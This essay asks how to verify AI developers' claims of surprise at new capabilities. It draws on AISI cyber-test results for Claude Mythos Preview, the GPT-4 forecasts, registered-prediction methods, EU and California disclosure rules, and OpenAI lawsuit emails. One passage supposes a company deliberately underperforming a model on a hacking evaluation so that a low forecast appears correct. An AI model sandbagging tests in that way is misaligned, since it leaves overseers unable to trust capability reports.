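Outsiders soon checked whether Mythos Preview's skills were real. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that has tracked AI models' hacking skills since 2023. In one set of tests, the model had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. It succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025.

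The institute had also built a simulated company network. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not complete another simulation, of an industrial control system. A month later, a newer version finished the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

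The simulations had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target. Within that limit, the results make it very unlikely that Anthropic had invented or grossly inflated the skill. They don't show what Anthropic expected, because the institute would have measured the same 73% whether the company had forecast that figure a year earlier or been astonished by it.

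The dispute over whether Mythos Preview followed the existing trend bears a little more directly on whether its capabilities were expected. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, argued in May 2026 that the model was near the trend. Anthropic's system card puts its gains above the previous trend. The essay *over eight months of progress in two* agrees with Anthropic, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. It estimates that Anthropic made as much progress in two months as would normally take half a year. The AI Security Institute called the model a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly, which partly supports both sides.

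If Marcus is right, extending the curve would have come close to predicting the result, and a claim that nobody could have foreseen it would be hard to defend. If the essay is right, extending the curve would have given too low an estimate. A general index can also stay near its trend while hacking ability jumps, because hacking makes up only a small part of the score. Marcus's argument most weakens Anthropic's description of the model as a "watershed moment for security". It does little to weaken a claim of surprise, since Carlini and colleagues had themselves called the trajectory clear.

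### The sceptic's argument

Sceptics often dismiss surprise claims because of who makes them. Set out in full, the argument is as follows.

1. The developer profits from claiming surprise.
2. It would make the claim whether or not it had been surprised.
3. The claim is therefore worthless as evidence.

Developers often do benefit from claiming surprise, but less than it seems. Most of the publicity about Mythos Preview came from what the model could do, and Anthropic got that publicity while saying that the progress should surprise nobody. Claiming surprise can also put off business customers, who want a supplier that understands its product. A sceptic therefore has to say which audience a particular claim was meant for and what the developer stood to gain by claiming surprise rather than just announcing the capability.

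The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is false as a general rule. Developers sometimes pass up good opportunities to claim surprise. Anthropic did so with the most dramatic model it had announced, and OpenAI's researchers did so with GPT-3's ability to learn from examples. These cases don't prove that developers claim surprise only when they feel it, since Anthropic may have preferred to appear in control of a dangerous model. The reliability of a developer's claim of surprise depends on how much more often it makes such claims when it was surprised than when it was not.

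The likelihood ratio expresses this. It is the probability that the developer makes the claim if the claim is true, divided by the probability that it makes the claim if the claim is false. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds by it:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(claim | true) / P(claim | false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company was surprised, which is odds of 1 to 1. If such companies claim surprise 80% of the time when they were surprised and 40% of the time when they were not, the ratio of those rates is 2. A claim of surprise then raises the odds to 2 to 1, and the reader's estimate rises to 67%. If they claim surprise 80% of the time in either case, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 50%. The table also includes a reader who starts at 20% and a statement that companies rarely make.

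| Made when true | Made when false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 2% | 10 | 91% | 71% |

In the middle row, the sceptic's case, a company is equally likely to claim surprise whether or not it was surprised. The claim is then worthless as evidence, and the reader should go on believing whatever the other evidence supports. The claim would be evidence against surprise only if the company made it more often when it had not been surprised than when it had, and a simple wish for publicity gives it no reason to do that. Many people therefore go too far when they treat the profit motive as a sign that the claim is false. The same reasoning applies to claims of foresight. Anyone who sets aside a company's claim of surprise because surprise attracts the press should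 also set aside its claims of foresight to shareholders.

A company's silence can also be evidence. In the first row, a surprised company says nothing 20% of the time and an unsurprised one 60% of the time, so a reader who starts at 50% and hears no claim should lower their belief that the company was surprised to 25%. Repeated claims add less evidence when they come from the same source. Two engineers who independently report surprise, each with a ratio of 2, would raise belief from 50% to 80%. If both are repeating a line from the press office, their reports count as one and raise belief only to 67%.

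All these percentages are invented. To estimate real ones, a researcher would need cases where documents record the developer's forecast, and could then count how often developers claimed surprise after good forecasts and after bad ones.

### Statements against interest

The last row of the table shows why an admission that is damaging to the speaker deserves more weight. People rarely make such statements even when they are true, but they make them much more rarely when they are false, and the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between those two rates. American courts rely on the same idea when they let a jury hear an absent witness's out-of-court statement if it was so contrary to the witness's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true.

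In its system card, excerpted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, Anthropic reports that several people claimed in the first weeks of internal use that Mythos Preview had independently made a major contribution to research. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. The company concluded that early claims of large gains "have not held up". This admission suggests that Anthropic was not trying only to impress its customers, since the original claims would have been more impressive.

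Even this admission partly served Anthropic's interests. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for models that speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and the company had concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross it. Smaller contributions from the model make that conclusion easier to defend, so the likelihood ratio is probably well below ten. The episode also shows that employees who work with a new model every day can sincerely overrate what it has done. Some of them would presumably have reported being surprised by something that had not happened.

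Claiming surprise is sometimes against a developer's interest, and readers then have more reason to believe the claim. A company launching an image generator loses nothing by saying it did not expect the model to draw sketches of cats as well, but a similar admission would hurt a company that has assured a government that its tests will find dangerous skills before release.

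## Forecasts made before the result, published and unpublished

A developer's memory and motives matter much less if it wrote down what it expected and other people can check the document. A registered prediction allows this check because the forecaster dates it, commits to it before the result, and says how to score it. OpenAI registered predictions for GPT-4 but published them only with the results. A European code of practice now commits some developers to forecasting dangerous capabilities, though the forecasts are mostly confidential.

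### What makes a forecast checkable

Anthropic could have registered a forecast in 2025 of how well its next large model would attack the Firefox browser. Claude Mythos Preview later produced a working exploit in 72% of its attempts. For the forecast to be useful, Anthropic would have had to name the test and fix its conditions, such as which of the browser's defences were on, what tools the model had and how many attempts it got. Otherwise the company could have made the forecast succeed or fail by changing the test. It would also have had to give a number, such as a 10% chance that the model succeeds in more than half of its attempts, or a range, such as 90% confidence that the success rate falls between 5% and 40%. A forecast that the model would be "good at hacking" would have been useless, because almost any result fits it.

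A forecast needs a date, which should come before any results that could have informed it. During training, staff watch the model's loss fall and can test intermediate versions, so a forecast from the final week may reveal little about what they expected at the start. The record should therefore list the results the forecasters had already seen.

A scoring rule, chosen before the result is known, sets how a forecast will be graded. For yes-or-no questions, the score can be the measure of surprise in bits, where a lower total is better. Statisticians call such a rule proper because forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Suppose a team thinks a capability has a 40% chance but registers 5%, so that it can later announce an impressive surprise. Given what it believes, its expected score is 0.4 × 4.3 + 0.6 × 0.07, or about 1.8 bits, compared with 0.97 bits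 if it had registered 40%.

For 90% ranges, a common scoring rule adds the range's width to 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If the result is 72%, a range from 5% to 40% scores 35 + 20 × 32 = 675. A more cautious range from 5% to 80% scores 75, and a range from 0% to 100%, which rules nothing out, scores 100. The forecaster has to publish every score, because anyone can look accurate by showing only the forecasts that came true.

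Finally, nobody should be able to alter the record unnoticed. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and with a modern function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that produces the same string. A company can put its forecast and a long random number in a file and publish only the string. After the result it publishes the file, and anyone can recompute the string to confirm that the forecast is the original. Without the random number, a rival could try every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

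A company can register a forecast without publishing it. Competitors learn nothing from a sealed forecast at the time, but it can still settle, years later, whether the company was surprised. An unrecorded expectation can't, because only the memories of the people who held it remain. Dated emails and spreadsheets are better evidence than memories but weaker than a sealed forecast. They sometimes come to light later, but until then the company can lose them or choose which ones to show.

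A company could seal ten forecasts of the same result, ranging from 5% to 95%, and later open only the one that suits it. To prevent this, someone outside the company has to keep a list of the sealed forecasts, and the company has to open all of them.

### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released with the model in March 2023, contains two forecasts. Tuning a very large training run by trial and error is too expensive, so OpenAI's engineers built software and training methods meant to behave predictably at every size. They tested whether they had succeeded by using small runs to predict the results of the largest one.

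The first forecast was of GPT-4's loss. OpenAI trained small models by the same method, none of them with more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

This is the scaling law from the start of the report, where c is the floor and b is negative. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data so the models could not do well by memorising it. The engineers made the prediction shortly after the run started and used no partial results from it.

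Extending a curve that far is a demanding test, because over a ten-thousandfold gap, an error of 0.01 in b changes the predicted value of aC^b by about 10%. OpenAI reports that the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" and plots the match, but doesn't state the predicted or actual loss in the text.

The second forecast was of a skill, which makes it more relevant to surprise claims. HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 small programming problems. For each problem the model writes a function in the language Python, and a program checks whether the function works. The pass rate is the share of the model's attempts that work. OpenAI found that the following relationship held approximately:

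−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α·C^(−k)

Here P is a set of problems, E_P is the average over that set, and α and k are fitted positive constants. The left-hand side is zero for a model that always succeeds and grows as the model fails more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is 2.0 for a model trained with 1/100,000 of the final computation and 1.0 for a model trained with 1/1,000. Since e^(−2) is 0.14 and e^(−1) is 0.37, these values mean typical pass rates of 14% and 37%. The hundredfold increase in computation halved the value, so a further thousandfold increase, which reaches the final computation, should divide it by about 2.8. That gives 0.35, or a pass rate of 70%.

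OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It then predicted GPT-4's performance by extrapolating from models that used at most one thousandth as much computation. It registered the predictions before training ended and says it used only information available before training began. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI plots. The predictions for the other five did "almost as well", the main exception being the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

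These forecasts partly answer CSET's objection that researchers had found smooth measures of ability only after seeing the jumps, because OpenAI chose a smooth measure of programming skill beforehand and, by its own account, used it to predict the performance of a much larger model. The forecasts also weaken the claim Ganguli and colleagues made a year earlier that laboratories can predict a model's loss but not its specific skills.

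### What the GPT-4 forecasts left out

OpenAI's programming forecast meets only some of the requirements for a registered prediction. The company named the test and described the method, but it did not report a calendar date, predicted figures or a scoring rule, or mention a sealed copy that an outsider could check. It published the forecasts together with the results, so readers have to trust that it made them when it says it did, and that it made no others that failed. It also chose which of the six groups to plot after seeing the results for all six.

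There is some reason to trust OpenAI's account, because the company volunteered the miss on the easiest problems when it could have left it out and few readers would have noticed. A company trying to exaggerate its foresight would more likely have reported six successes. But OpenAI did not state the size of the miss, and a mostly successful forecast was good publicity for a company whose business depended on scaling laws.

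A larger limitation is that the forecast excluded the 15 hardest problems, 9% of the benchmark, where a sudden improvement would be most striking. OpenAI's method works only if every small model solves every problem at least once in a large number of attempts, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, 1,000 attempts have a 90% chance of producing no success, and the problem looks impossible. OpenAI had therefore shown that it could forecast the growth of a skill that small models already had to a slight degree, but not the appearance of a skill that they appeared to lack.

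OpenAI also did not describe forecasts for the results that attracted the most attention. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. If someone at OpenAI recalls being astonished by that score, the registered predictions can't help verify the recollection. Even for HumanEval, OpenAI published no forecast of GPT-4's headline score of 67.0%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5. Outsiders made forecasts about GPT-4 before its release, but those can't show what OpenAI's staff believed.

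OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise from the odds, ignoring the outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse at this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone who had extrapolated from those models would have expected a poor score. But Google researchers had recently reported similar reversals, so a well-informed forecaster might have allowed for one.

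OpenAI ended its account with a plan to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped that other developers would do the same. This would be a higher standard than it had met with GPT-4, when it made its predictions during training. To cover "various capabilities", the predictions would also have to include more than programming. To show that it had followed this plan for a later model, OpenAI would need to produce a forecast dated before that model's training began, whether published at the time or sealed.

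### Forecasting when a skill will appear

OpenAI's method extrapolates from small models to a large one. Another approach is to monitor a single model during training for signs that a skill is about to appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports a test of this approach on very small models, with predictions recorded more thoroughly than OpenAI's were. The preprint is dated July 2026 and appeared that September.

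The skill was induction, which means continuing a pattern seen earlier in a text. If one symbol was followed by another, a model with this skill predicts the second when the first appears again. Earlier research had found that networks first form a simpler component, which uses information from the symbol immediately before the current one. Howe trained 30 two-layer networks on an artificial language with identical settings, changing only the random starting point. The networks acquired the skill after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. In every network, the simpler component had already crossed a fixed threshold, typically 975 steps earlier. The networks formed the component in nearly the same order as they acquired the skill, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on the loss ranked the networks equally well, but it gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected the change while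 it was happening.

Howe then set a rule that the skill should appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the mechanism crosses the threshold, and put it in a public code repository before training any of the networks that would test it. The prediction was right for all ten networks of a wider design and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language. Getting 19 out of 20 right is consistent with the rule's intended accuracy of 90% but doesn't prove it, since a rule that was right only 80% of the time would do at least this well in about 7% of such tests.

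Howe also made networks that could not learn the skill, either by removing repetition from their training text or by giving them only one layer. The warning sign would be of little use if it also appeared in these networks, but in the simple languages it never did. Howe then designed a language in which the simpler mechanism was useful for another purpose. In that language, the original rule gave a false alarm in all ten networks that could not learn the skill. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of the skill in the network's behaviour, gave no false alarms.

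The rule's fixed timing failed under other changes. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, more than doubled the delay between the warning and the skill. Howe therefore replaced the fixed number of steps with a proportion. The skill tends to appear when training has run about 1.19 times as long as it had at the warning. Howe registered a range around this figure too, and it held for all five new networks.

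The preprint lists the registered predictions that failed alongside those that succeeded, so readers can judge the whole record. Its main weakness is that no third party held the forecasts. Howe controls the repository, although it is public, which makes later changes easier to spot.

As Howe acknowledges, these experiments differ greatly from the training of leading models. All the training ran on one consumer graphics card. Researchers know which mechanism precedes induction, but do not know of one that precedes skill at breaking into computers or planning an attack. A laboratory also trains its largest model only once, so it has no identical runs from which to learn the usual delay and no matching model that cannot acquire the skill. It often changes its training methods between models, which can alter the timing.

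Even a successful version would give limited warning. If a skill appeared on day 90 of a training run, then going by the proportion Howe found, the warning would come on about day 76. That would leave two weeks to prepare safeguards, but it would be too late to show what the company had expected when it decided to build the model. The method also works only if someone has already named the skill, so it could not have warned OpenAI that DALL·E would redraw a photograph of a cat as a sketch.

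### A target that OpenAI graded itself

Companies more often announce targets than forecasts. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set the goal of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and said the company might miss it. OpenAI judged, based on its own measurements, that it met the goal on time. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the research priorities. Help Net Security (2026) reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

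The announcement had a date and was public nearly a year before the result, which is more than OpenAI offered for GPT-4. The company would now find it awkward to say that it had never imagined its models doing research of this kind. But a target doesn't show how likely the company thought success was. Executives may set a goal they think has a 30% chance, to motivate their staff, or one they think has a 90% chance, to be sure of a success to announce. The public cannot tell which kind of goal this was, and hitting it would carry 1.7 bits of surprise in the first case and 0.15 in the second.

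Another problem is that OpenAI set and defined the goal, ran the measurements and announced the verdict itself. The term "research intern" is also vague enough to leave room for judgement. Someone could reasonably say that an intern who needs help with most half-day tasks is not yet doing the job, or that human interns need at least as much help. A company in this position would be tempted to declare success in either case, so its verdict is only weak evidence that it met the goal.

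OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company could turn this target into a registered prediction by setting the tasks and the pass mark now, stating a probability, and letting an outside group grade the result.

### What companies must disclose today

Many developers have written safety policies that describe how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these policies and identifies nine common elements, none of which is a forecast of what the next model will be able to do. The closest is the capability threshold, which nine of the policies contain. A company that sets a threshold names a capability in advance, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards it would require if a model reached it, but doesn't have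 to estimate when that will happen.

Companies must form some expectation of what a model will probably do in order to plan their tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry association, lists "expected model capabilities" among the factors that determine how a developer tests a model. It also discusses how to decide which training runs deserve closer testing. Test plans are therefore a place to look for prior expectations, even at companies that make no formal forecasts.

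External reviewers could see more of a developer's forecasts than the public does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, provides for Risk Reports that the company can redact before publication, and for outside review of them. According to Anthropic, an April update gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, the authority to request such a review. A reviewer who saw a dated forecast could confirm it without making it public.

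The European Union goes furthest towards requiring forecasts. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary. For each serious risk, a signatory normally defines tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

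Suppose a company estimates a 10% chance that one of its models will reach the next tier of cyberattack capability within a year, and a model does so after six months. If the company then says the result surprised it, an official who has the estimate can confirm the claim. If the estimate had been 70%, the official would have good reason to doubt the claim. However, the estimates cover only capabilities that create serious risks, so they could not be used to check claims about translation or drawing. A tier is also broad, and a company might foresee that a model would reach it without foreseeing the particular skill that qualified it for that tier.

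The Code comes close to requiring companies to deposit their forecasts confidentially with a regulator. Signatories must give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, unredacted access to their safety frameworks within five business days of confirming them. They must give every update a version number, a date and an explanation of the changes. If a company quietly revised its estimate after an unexpected test result, the regulator would have both versions.

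Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model. It must describe in general terms how they plan to develop the model over the next six months and how the capabilities of future versions may differ. For their most capable models, they normally have to update the report at least every six months. This could produce a regular series of short-range forecasts, although a company could meet the requirement with a vague statement, such as that reasoning will improve.

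The Code has no measure requiring companies to score their estimates once the outcome is known. Its closest provision is that companies must allow a margin of safety when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. That margin should reflect uncertainty in their assessments, and the Code gives the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one example. To take that accuracy into account, a company would have to check its old estimates against what happened.

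The estimates should also use information from models already in use. Signatories promise to make their best efforts to collect this information, which could include capabilities that users discover long after release. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office discussed this kind of monitoring at a meeting of the signatories' taskforce in July 2026.

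The public will see much less. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information, so a company could probably leave out its timeline estimates. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential. Under the Code, the Office will also treat information about a company's future plans as subject to change. That is fair to a company that revises an honest forecast, but it means anyone checking a surprise claim has to find the version in force before the result.

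California's law has no comparable requirement. The law, archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they define and test for dangerous capabilities. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments before or when they release a new model. Because the model already exists by then, the summaries can report what the company found without revealing what it had expected.

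Two other provisions could help investigators check surprise claims. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years. If a company redacted a forecast, investigators could later ask for the original. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A company might break this rule if it publicly claimed surprise at a dangerous capability that its own assessments had predicted. A company that had made no prediction would avoid this risk, which gives companies another reason not to write one down.

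### Proposals for forecasts before training

In 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to assess their models' risks "before and during training" and to be open about how they did so. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) proposes what they should disclose. The list includes the expected training dates and amount of computation, a description of the data, the capability level the company expects the model to reach, and whether it expects the model to approach any of its risk thresholds.

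Belfield argues that these items can be used to check one another. Scaling laws imply that computation, data and training time should be in a certain proportion and together indicate a certain level of capability. If a company reported an enormous training run but predicted only a slight improvement, a regulator could ask why. Early notice would also let testers reserve time, and let schools and police forces consider how the model might affect their work. After release, anyone with the forecast could compare it with the result, and could compare companies that made precise forecasts with those that made vague ones.

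Belfield does not expect the forecasts to be perfect. Training on this scale is inexact and can produce surprises despite a company's best efforts, so the proposal also asks companies to explain how they will watch for them during training.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a stricter system, modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A company would need a regulator's permission before starting a training run above a set amount of computation. The authorisation would specify estimates of how the model's capabilities will progress, a timetable and agreed safety measures. The paper also recommends considering further capability estimates at checkpoints during training, to gauge how unpredictable progress is. A regulator could then compare the predictions with results as they came in, and learn of a bad forecast before the run finished.

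| Rule or proposal | What the developer says about future capabilities | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety framework | When it expects a model to pass the highest risk tier reached so far | The AI Office in full; the public at most in summary |
| EU Code, model report | How versions planned for the next six months may differ | The AI Office in full; the public at most in summary |
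| California's SB 53 | No forecast required | Nobody |
| Belfield | The capability level it expects before training | The public, or trusted bodies such as the home government |
| *Certified Safe* | How it expects capabilities to progress during training | A regulator that must approve the run |

### Arguments for secrecy

Developers have reasonable objections to publishing such forecasts. Competitors could learn what to aim for, and how quickly, from a forecast of what the next model will do, with dates and computing costs. Belfield accepts that companies may regard all of this as commercially sensitive. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it declined to reveal GPT-4's size, the computing power it used or how it assembled the training data.

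But OpenAI published its GPT-4 forecasts without revealing those secrets. Its charts give each model's computation as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see how far the company extrapolated without learning the actual amounts. A forecast also loses commercial value once the model is on sale and competitors can test it. Competition is therefore a good reason to delay publishing a forecast, but a weaker reason never to publish it.

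Security is a stronger objection in some cases. If a developer announced that a model in training would probably be able to attack power stations, foreign intelligence services might try to steal the model. Belfield proposes giving the public a limited statement and governments the details. The details would then be only as secure as those governments keep them, and an agency that held every laboratory's forecasts would itself become a target. To protect the confidential risk summaries that California collects, SB 53 restricts access to officials who need to know and exempts the summaries from public records requests.

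A company that knows others will score its forecasts could also manipulate them. It could register many easy predictions to build a good record, or give ranges too wide to be wrong. A proper scoring rule penalises needlessly wide ranges but does nothing about easy questions. The company also has some control over the results. If it had predicted a low score on a hacking test, it could put little effort into getting the model's best performance and then report that the prediction had come true.

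Writing up these predictions should be the smallest concern, since it would cost a tiny fraction of what the training run costs. Belfield points out that a large run already involves months of planning and internal checks, and that companies should already have such predictions if they are keeping their Seoul commitments.

A dated forecast that gave a dangerous capability a 2% chance, with careful reasons, would support a defence of unforeseeability much better than an executive's recollection. Lawyers will still object that plaintiffs could use a written forecast against the company. Legislators could reduce this fear by limiting how plaintiffs may use registered forecasts. The European Code offers a similar protection by stating that a company does not admit wrongdoing when it reports a serious incident.

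A company could meet several of these objections by depositing sealed forecasts with an independent auditor. Before training, the auditor would choose the tests, including some the company would not have picked, and fix the test conditions. The company would record its probabilities, and the auditor would publish a hash of the file and the number of forecasts in it. After the model's release, the auditor would run the tests, score every forecast and publish the scores. It could withhold details of dangerous capabilities and still report, for example, that the company made 60 forecasts and underestimated the probability of most of the skills that appeared.

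This arrangement has weaknesses. An auditor that depends on the company's fees may be lenient. A court could order the auditor to open the file, so the arrangement would do little to reduce legal exposure. Staff might also give the auditor cautious numbers they don't believe, especially if nobody's pay or reputation depends on the score. Asking several people to forecast separately would make this harder and show how much they disagreed.

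No list of tests can include a skill that nobody has thought of, but forecasters can estimate how often such skills will turn up. Before training a model, a company could register the probability that, within a year of release, someone will demonstrate a capability that crosses one of the company's risk thresholds and that none of its planned tests covers. The auditor would need to decide what counts, and one model would provide only one yes-or-no result. But if a company gave this a 5% chance for each of ten models and it happened with four of them, that would be good evidence that the company was underestimating how often its tests would miss such capabilities. If the true rate were 5%, four or more cases in ten would occur only about one time in a thousand.

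## Reconstructing what developers expected from documents and testimony

Most surprise claims concern models for which nobody outside the company has seen a forecast. To check such a claim, an investigator has to rely on what people at the company wrote, paid for or later remembered. OpenAI is the easiest developer to study this way, because a lawsuit has made many of its early emails public and several of the people who built GPT-3 have talked about it at length.

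### Ranking the evidence

A good record of an expectation needs a date, a number, and an author with little reason to impress anyone. The table ranks the usual substitutes for a forecast from most to least useful.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Email or memo from before the result | What one named person believed on a known date | The writer may be trying to persuade the reader, and somebody chose which messages to release |
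| Draft or test plan | That someone thought the skill possible | An unlikely skill may still be worth testing for |
| Budget or launch preparations | That managers were confident enough to pay | A large enough prize justifies spending on a long shot |
| Sworn testimony | What a witness will maintain under questioning | An oath does nothing for a faulty memory |
| Interview soon after the result | A fresh impression | The speaker is usually promoting the product |
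| Recollection years later | Which episodes now seem important to the speaker | Hindsight and frequent retelling |

An email can come close to being a forecast. On 12 July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote to Elon Musk, then one of its main donors, that the organisation would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially every year. He added that it had reason to believe artificial general intelligence (AGI) could be built "with less than $10B in hardware". OpenAI later published the email in a blog post about Musk. The email is dated and gives a specific figure, but Sutskever was writing to a donor and had reason to make the project sound both urgent and affordable.

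Diaries can be franker than public statements because they aren't written for outside readers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk* reports that Musk's lawyers obtained private notes from 2017 in which OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon". Equally frank notes by a GPT-3 engineer about the model's prospects would be excellent evidence of what that engineer expected, though a single entry might record a passing mood instead of a settled opinion.

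People often treat a test that a company built beforehand as proof that it saw the skill coming, but the test shows much less than that. Building one makes sense whenever

p × V > c

where p is the chance that the model has the skill, V is the value of finding out before release, and c is the cost of the test. The decision to build it shows only that p was above c/V. If the test cost $20,000 and an undetected hacking skill could cost the company $10 million, that threshold is 0.2%. A team could build the test, watch the model pass it, and honestly report nearly 9 bits of surprise.

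An investigator also needs to know when the developers built a test. OpenAI's researchers wrote ten arithmetic tests for GPT-3, but readers can't tell from the published paper whether they wrote them before training or after somebody noticed that the model could add. An investigator could find that out from dated files.

The same inequality applies to budgets. A rational company that spends $10 million on a training run that would be worth $50 million if it succeeded must think success is at least 20% likely. Announced budgets are less informative than actual spending. When Brockman and Sam Altman planned in 2015 to raise $100 million, Musk urged them to announce $1 billion instead "to avoid sounding hopeless", according to an email OpenAI published in March 2024.

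Product decisions can also have several motives. OpenAI hid the written-out reasoning of o1-preview, its first publicly released reasoning model, from users. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the main purpose was to avoid pressure to make the reasoning presentable, so that staff could keep monitoring what the model was really doing. A secondary purpose, he writes, was to stop rivals from training their own models on it. An outsider who knew only that the reasoning was hidden could have inferred either that OpenAI expected its models to need watching or that it expected competitors to copy them.

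Sworn testimony discourages lying, and cross-examination can expose a lie, particularly if the opposing lawyers have old emails to show the witness. Neither the oath nor cross-examination helps when a witness has sincerely misremembered, and a witness can usually say "I don't recall" safely. Testimony given nine years after an event may well be worse evidence of what developers expected than an interview from the following week, so the order in the table is only a guide.

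### What the lawsuit has released

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission. OpenAI responded by publishing some of his emails, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI used them to show he had endorsed its fundraising. In one he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI published more emails that December, and others came out through the court case. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages from both sources, which makes it easier to follow exchanges that one party quoted only in part.

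The collection is large, but almost all of it concerns who promised what to whom. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes the 2017 email in which Sutskever and Brockman worry that Musk wants absolute control of any AGI the company builds, and that Altman may have political goals. The 2026 trial gradually added exhibits. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* highlights the gift of a supercomputer from Nvidia's chief executive, Musk's part in drafting the mission statement, and the founders' quarrels over structure.

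Lawyers had little reason to ask a witness whether anyone had expected GPT-3 to write Python, since the answer would have helped neither party. OpenAI's staff might have exchanged many messages about what language models would learn to do without any becoming public, so the lack of such messages in the released emails is almost no evidence that nobody made predictions. The emails are more useful for learning how much computing power the founders thought they would need, because money was part of the dispute.

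### What OpenAI expected from larger models

Pachocki writes that progress in AI comes mainly from computing power, and that OpenAI "deeply internalized this around 2017", after larger runs had repeatedly improved results in several projects. The company then sought far more computing power than it had planned. His essay dates from September 2026, so this is a nine-year-old memory and belongs in the bottom row of the table. But his account gives a date and a decision, so it can be checked.

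The records support him on computing power. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had concluded in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, many times the $100 million two of its founders had first planned to raise. That account is also retrospective, but Sutskever wrote his July 2017 email within months of when OpenAI says it reached that conclusion.

None of this shows that OpenAI expected GPT-3. OpenAI links its discovery that it needed more computing power to its work on a program that played the video game Dota. In a footnote, Pachocki lists the projects that had convinced the company: robotics, programs that learned by playing against themselves, and, "in retrospect most notably", networks that modelled language. By writing "in retrospect", he admits that language was one promising project among several in 2017 and became the important one only because of later events.

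Even people who believed in scaling seem to have underestimated what it would cost. Sutskever estimated that building AGI would take at most $10 billion of hardware, whereas Anthropic alone has now agreed to buy $475 billion of computing capacity over a decade. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because much of Anthropic's capacity will serve customers and people still disagree about what would count as AGI.

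Dario Amodei remembers OpenAI taking longer to accept scaling than Pachocki does. In an interview with Nikhil Kamath, transcribed by The Singju Post, he says that he saw the "first glimmers of the scaling laws" in 2019, with GPT-2, and that many people "inside and outside" did not believe in them at all. He and his co-founders were still "starting to convince" OpenAI when they left to found Anthropic. If Amodei is right, Pachocki's "we" does not describe many of his colleagues.

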